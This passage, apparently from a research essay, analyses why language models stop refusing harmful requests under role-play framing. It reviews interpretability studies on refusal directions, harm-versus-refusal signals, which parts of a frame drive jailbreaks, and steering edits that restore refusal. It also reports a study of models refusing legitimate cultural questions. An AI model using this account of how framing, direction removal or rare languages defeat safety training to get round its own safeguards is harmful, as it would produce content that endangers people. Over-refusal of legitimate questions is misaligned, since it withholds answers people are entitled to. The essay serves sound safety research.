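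Researchers could also swap the openings, starting the model's answer to the story with a refusal and its answer to the plain request with a line of narration. If each answer followed its opening, the story would affect the model only by changing the first few tokens of the answer. If the model abandoned the refusal and went back to answering R, the story would also affect later tokens.

### The five questions applied to shallow refusal

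In the weak sense, shallow refusal means only that a model's safeguards did not go deep enough, and the only evidence for this is that the model answered. In the strong sense, it means that safety training changed the model's predictions for later tokens much less than for early ones, which researchers can check on fixed texts. The table shows what the strong claim explains about each of the two steps of a harmful answer.

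| Question | Why the model continues | Why it begins without refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds to the effect? | Yes | No, it only locates the failure at the opening |
| Measurable without the outcome? | Yes, token by token on fixed texts | No separate measure of what the story changes |
| Names parts and activities? | Training examples and their effect at each position, but no parts of the network | No |
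| Predicts untried interventions? | Yes, recovery training should lower *b* | No, *a* has to come from another account |
| Parts really there? | The pattern is, in several models, but its cause is disputed | None named |

Someone could try to fill the right-hand column by adding that safety training affects only openings that resemble those of plain answers. This would explain why the story succeeds, and researchers could test it by measuring the resemblance in advance, but it would also describe a coverage gap.

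## Where the accounts make incompatible predictions, and what measurements inside models show

If a model refuses R when asked plainly but answers it in a story, its processing of the two prompts differs somewhere between reading the request and writing its first word. Researchers can record the hidden states over that stretch, and the strong versions of the accounts make incompatible predictions about them.

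| Strong reading | Is harm still recognized inside the frame? | Does recognition reach the response start? | Does a change of character cause the answer? | Is the cause the same across frames and models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage gap (recognition) | No | No, there is none to pass on | No | Varies with the training data |
| Coverage gap (action) | Yes | Not in a form that triggers refusal | No | Varies with the training data |
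| Competing objectives in the running model | Yes | Yes, but a stronger pull outweighs it | Only by adding to the pull | The same contest with different weights |
| Assistant replaced | Either | Either, as the new character may ignore it | Yes | Yes, wherever a frame changes the speaker |
| Assistant retained | Yes | Yes, but the Assistant allows the content as fiction | No | Only in fiction and role-play |
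| Shallow refusal | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | The same weakness in later tokens |

The accounts conflict most sharply over whether framing removes the model's recognition of harm or leaves it intact but without effect on the response. The coverage account's claim that safety training did not cover stories does not settle this by itself. The missing coverage could have left a recognition gap or an action gap, and these predict opposite answers in the second column.

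To test these predictions, researchers need a sign of recognized harm that is separate from refusal. The earliest measurements did not provide one.

### One direction for refusal, or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average hidden state on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones to get a direction. Chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but removing this direction from their hidden states largely disabled refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

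The direction clearly controls refusal, but what it represents is less clear. Chat models refuse most harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones, so the average difference between the two sets combines a signal that the request is harmful with a signal that a refusal comes next. If a story lowered a model's position along this direction, we couldn't tell which signal had changed.

Later work also found more than one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimization procedure instead of averaging. They searched for directions that make refusal more likely when added and that, when removed, affect refusal of harmful requests but not answers to harmless ones. They found whole cones of these directions, in which any mixture of the basic directions also controls refusal. Some of the directions were independent,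 meaning that an intervention on one left the other's effect unchanged. Being at right angles doesn't guarantee this, because later blocks of the network combine the directions.

But different directions don't always have different effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with the safety-related ones closer to one another. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. So even if two frames affect different directions, that would not be enough to show that the frames work in different ways.

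### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful instructions that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They recorded hidden states at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that introduce the model's turn.

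At the end of the instruction, the model's internal states grouped instructions by whether they were harmful, even when the model went on to answer them. By the end of the prompt, the states grouped instructions by what the model was about to do, so the harmful instructions it answered resembled the harmless ones it answered.

The researchers then tested whether the harm direction affects the model's judgment. They asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. Adding the harm direction changed the usual answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

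The effect of the harm direction is more informative, because a simple push toward refusal would be unlikely to produce the word "Certainly". The effect of the refusal direction is ambiguous, because "No" is the correct answer but also close to the language of refusal, so the direction might produce it whatever the model judged. In the comments on a forum post about the study, a reader asked whether answering "No" counts as refusing at all. The reply conceded that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting words of refusal. "Shallow" here refers to the wording of the answer rather than to a position within it.

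Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was generally low for jailbreaks, but the harm signal remained strong for some kinds. On one model, a detector based on the harm signal correctly classified 75% of the harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for a separate safety model. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) similarly found that an early pattern of activity involved in producing refusals often persisted even when an attack had suppressed the refusal signal at the end of processing.

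Other attacks do seem to remove recognition. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, placed attacks on a plane with one axis for harm and one for refusal. Successful attacks suppressed one or the other before the model generated anything, and different classes of attack occupied separate regions. Both sides of the conflict in the table therefore describe something that happens in language models, but it is still unclear which of them happens inside a frame.

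### What role-play changes inside a model

The most direct evidence comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, who found that refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4% under role-play. They measured what they call a contrast, the average difference in hidden states between harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, at the request's tokens and at the start of the response.

They then scored how much of the plain contrast survived in the role-play:

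score = (length of framed contrast ÷ length of plain contrast) × cosine of the angle between them

A score near 1 means role-play left the contrast almost unchanged, and a score near 0 means little of it remained along the original direction. For Llama, the framed contrast at the request was 0.991 times as long as the plain one, with a cosine of 0.809, which gives a score of about 0.80. At the response start, the corresponding figures were 0.287 and 0.470, for a score of about 0.13. The researchers' average is 0.14 because they calculated the score for each block before averaging.

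The table shows the scores on one benchmark, averaged over the last quarter of each network. "Lost" covers requests that the model refused when they were made plainly but not in role-play, and "kept" covers those it refused in both forms.

| Model | At the request, lost | At the request, kept | At the response start, lost | At the response start, kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
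| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | None kept | 0.07 | None kept |

The score at the request is about the same whether or not the model still refused, and in Gemma it is slightly higher when the model stopped refusing. The score at the response start is two to three times as high when the model still refused. On the second benchmark, the first three models scored 0.79 to 0.85 at the request when they stopped refusing. At the response start, they scored 0.17 to 0.25 when they stopped refusing and 0.35 to 0.40 when they still refused.

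Some groups were very small. In one role-play, Llama stopped refusing 453 requests and still refused only 4. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a common reference direction and left out role-plays in which fewer than 5, 10 or 20 refusals remained. The difference at the start of the response remained each time. They also found the same general pattern in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, in role-plays written by other language models, and in Qwen3 when it reasoned before answering, although they measured Qwen3 before its reasoning began.

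Part of the high score at the request follows from the models' architecture, which limits what the score means. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so instructions that come after the request cannot change the states at the request. The role and most of the scenario come before the request, so they could have weakened the contrast, but they did so only modestly.

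The score at the response start also depends partly on the outcome it is meant to explain. When asked plainly, the model is about to refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one. In a successful role-play it is about to answer both, so the two states should look more alike for that reason alone. The distance measure used by Kang and colleagues has the same problem. But the outcome can't be the whole explanation here. When the model still refused the harmful request under role-play, it was about to treat the two requests differently, yet the score was only about 0.3, so role-play evidently weakens the contrast even when it doesn't change the answer.

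Finally, the scores show that the original contrast shrank, but the response start may still have carried some trace of the harm. A signal may be too small to trigger refusal and still be easy for a probe to detect.

### Which parts of the frame matter

Each role-play had three parts: a role for the model, a scenario around the request, and instructions about the task and the form of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Some answers were neither refusals nor harmful, so the rows do not add up to 100%.

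| Text around the request | Refused | Answered harmfully |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Role | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Role and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Role and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

The scenario alone raised the rate of harmful answers by about 5 percentage points, and the instructions alone raised it by about 12. Together they raised it by 52, so the effect cannot be divided into a separate share for each. The table also shows that the rate of harmful answers can differ even when refusal rates are similar. Two of the combinations lowered refusal to about 24%, but one produced harmful answers 15 points more often than the other.

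These figures depend on an automated judge, which marked about 16% of the responses in the four-model version of the experiment as uncertain. If all the uncertain labels were wrong in the least favorable way, the scenario and the instructions would each still increase harmful answers when the other was present, but the extra effect of adding a role to both, 12.4 points on average, could disappear or reverse.

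To test whether each part works by changing the model's internal states at the start of the response, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged those states with and without the part. They then shifted the states for other harmful requests by the difference between the two averages, without changing the prompts. The table shows the resulting change in the rate of harmful answers, in percentage points.

| Effect that the edit reverses | Llama | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
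| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario, with instructions present | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Instructions, with scenario present | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Role, with both present | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Reversing the effect of the scenario or the instructions made every model safer, while reversing the effect of the role made a clear difference only in Gemma. But reversing the scenario's effect also increased refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so part of the safety gain was a general increase in refusal.

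The researchers also searched Llama for the components responsible. Replacing the outputs of a few attention heads with those from a run without the scenario reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points. For the instructions, the largest reduction was 33.3 points, from replacing the output of a component that processes each token separately. The opposite replacements increased harmful answers by only 20.5 and 10.9 points, so these outputs did more to sustain a harmful answer than to cause one.

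The attention heads seemed to respond to whether the prompt asked the model to carry out an activity or to analyze it, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also altered their effect. The researchers also could not show that one component acted through another. They describe their result as "combined influence, not a pathway", which makes it a mechanism sketch in Craver's terms.

The findings are also limited because the models are small and open, and the search for components covered only one of them. For three models, only the plain prompts included a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant. But Gemma, which had no such instruction with either kind of prompt, produced similar scores, and the experiments on the separate parts kept this setting fixed.

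### What the result means for each account

The measurements support the recognition-gap account least. If role-play kept the model from recognizing harm, the contrast at the request should have shrunk, and shrunk most where refusal was lost. Neither effect was large. The account could be revised to say that the states at the request reflect harmful wording, but the model no longer classifies the request as a whole as harmful in that setting. The scores alone can't rule this out, because the paired requests necessarily differed in wording.

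An action gap predicts both halves of the pattern. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the kind of failure that a lack of role-play examples would have to produce, but they did not change any training data, so they have not shown that such a lack caused it.

The competing-objectives explanation also requires the model to recognize the harm, so the result supports it to that extent. But its simplest version, in which a story leaves the harm signal intact and outweighs it with a pull toward answering, is hard to reconcile with the measurement at the start of the response. Suppose the harm signal there is 3 for R and 0 for its harmless counterpart, and the story adds a pull of 4 toward answering both. Subtracting one state from the other cancels the pull and leaves a contrast of 3, the same as without the story. On this version, the contrast should have stayed near full strength, but it fell to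 about a tenth.

This argument assumes that the pull is equal for both requests and that the two signals add. The account could still be right if the contest takes place earlier in the network and the start of the response mostly carries the result. Defending it would then require identifying where the contest happens, which nobody has done.

The result weakens the version of persona attribution in which assigning a role is enough to replace the Assistant. A role by itself raised harmful answers by less than 4 points, and reversing its effect did almost nothing in the two Qwen models. But a scenario and a set of instructions can also suggest who is speaking, and the Assistant Axis experiments showed that a model's position between the Assistant and other characters can affect compliance. Persona attribution could therefore be revised to claim that the frame as a whole changes the speaker.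 Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure the speaker separately, so their data can neither support nor refute this version.

If the Assistant remains as author, we should expect recognition at the request. The weak contrast at the start of the response is harder to interpret. It could mean that the Assistant has judged the content acceptable in this setting, or that it never applied its judgment.

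These measurements don't count against the shallow refusal account, because they were all made before the answer began. They add to the account by showing that role-play changes the relevant states before the model reaches the opening of its answer, where Qi and colleagues found the largest effect of safety training.

### Why restoring refusal does not choose among them

In another experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the difference between the plain and framed contrasts and added it to the states at the start of the response. With the best settings, this restored up to 100% of the lost refusals, which does not necessarily mean that they had found and repaired the cause.

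But the edit restores the contrast at the start of the response, whatever weakened it. The contrast might be weak because training never connected harm with refusal in role-play, because a tendency to comply had already outweighed competing tendencies, or because the model was speaking as another character. Restoring it could produce a refusal in all three cases, since the edit acts after the point where the accounts disagree.

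In a simpler, older example, Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless instructions by adding a direction to their activations. This doesn't imply that the models had previously complied because of a loss of refusal. Producing a refusal by changing an internal state shows that the state controls refusal, but not why a model failed to refuse before.

The restoring edits were also exploratory, since the researchers calculated and tested them on the same requests. In Qwen3, the best edit at the one strength tested restored nearly all refusals in two of the role-plays but raised the refusal rate by only 0.2 points in a third. A different strength might have worked there, but the result is a reason not to assume that one edit works for every frame.

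### Knowledge that is missing and knowledge that is blocked

Research on a quite different subject shows how much can depend on the distinction between losing information and failing to use it. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused a question, they looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the permitted answers and calculated the average answer these implied. They scored it against the real survey:

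score = 1 − (distance from the survey average ÷ length of the answer scale)

On a scale from 1 to 4, for instance, an answer of 3.5 would score 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5 if the survey average were 2.

On 29 sensitive questions, the answers that models withheld scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers they gave. Withheld answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 models that had been through safety training or similar post-training. Zahraei and colleagues call this an "alignment veto", meaning that the model has the information but its refusal training blocks it. Changing the strength of a refusal direction moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, and removing the direction released the answer the model had already encoded.

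The researchers classed 11 of the 29 questions as cases of suppression, and another 9 as cases where models answered freely but inaccurately. The two problems need different fixes. Asking how an average citizen would respond recovered some of the suppressed answers, but the researchers expect that only better training data will help with the inaccurate ones.

The gap between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, and it compares questions that models refused with questions they answered, which may differ in difficulty. The difference in averages also did not appear on a broader set of 222 questions. More importantly, these models refused legitimate questions, which is the reverse of framing vulnerability, where a model that answers R in a story refuses too little. So the study does not show how models treat harm they recognize inside a frame. It does show that "the model lacks it" and "the model has it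 but does not use it" are separate failures that can look the same in a model's outputs.

Translated requests offer a closer comparison because translation, like framing, leaves the content of a request roughly the same while moving it away from most safety training. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated 385 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts into 18 languages. Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the languages with the most training data, and over 70% in those with less.

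Both failures appeared as the languages became rarer. For a middle group that included Turkish and Hindi, a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even in languages where the model often failed to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probe did little better than chance in the later blocks. These readings came from the end of the prompt, so in the middle group some information about harm had reached the start of the response without triggering a refusal.

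This suggests that the two versions of the coverage gap may not always be rivals. When a request is slightly outside the range of safety training, the model may still recognize that it is harmful but not refuse it. When a request is much further outside, the model may not recognize the harm either. On this view, the role-plays tested so far are only slightly outside that range. The comparison with rare languages is only an analogy, because a rare language makes text harder to understand in a way that a story in plain English does not.

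### The compatibility argument on the evidence

The argument that all four accounts are compatible assumes that framing vulnerability is one phenomenon. The evidence favors this assumption at a coarse level. Across four role-plays, four small models and one larger model, the contrast held up at the request and weakened at the start of the response.

At a finer level, the results are less unified. Within a single model, the scenario and the instructions had their largest effects through different components. The same kind of edit restored refusal in some role-plays but not others, and the role mattered in Gemma but hardly at all in the Qwen models. Training also affects what a frame can disrupt. Nguyen and colleagues used different methods to train the same base models to refuse, and found that each method produced a different refusal direction. In all three model families, the directions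 from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning.

The coarse pattern may also be weak evidence of a common cause. Any frame that leads a model to answer must somehow stop recognized harm from producing a refusal, so several different failures could all produce weak contrasts at the start of the response. The four main role-plays also all gave the model a professional task, such as writing an analysis or a report, and none was an ordinary short story or a story within a story. Danilov and colleagues found that features typical of the Assistant often remained active in role-play but almost vanished in stories, so the two frames may work differently.

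So the first premise holds as a description of the failure, but it hasn't been shown to hold for the cause. If failures under different frames have different causes, each of the four accounts could be true of some cases without all four describing one failure at different levels.

The second premise, that each account answers a different question, is still reasonable for two of them. A coverage gap, as a claim about training history, concerns how the model came to be the way it is, and shallow refusal mainly concerns why an answer continues once it has begun.

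The claim that the accounts answer different questions fails for the strong readings of what happens inside the model. The recognition-gap and action-gap accounts disagree about whether the model still registers the harm. If it does, an action gap, competing objectives and persona attribution are all explanations of why registering the harm has so little effect at the start of the response. The first is that training never connected recognition to action in this setting, the second is that a stronger objective prevailed, and the third is that a different character was speaking. These explanations may be compatible, but not because they answer different questions.
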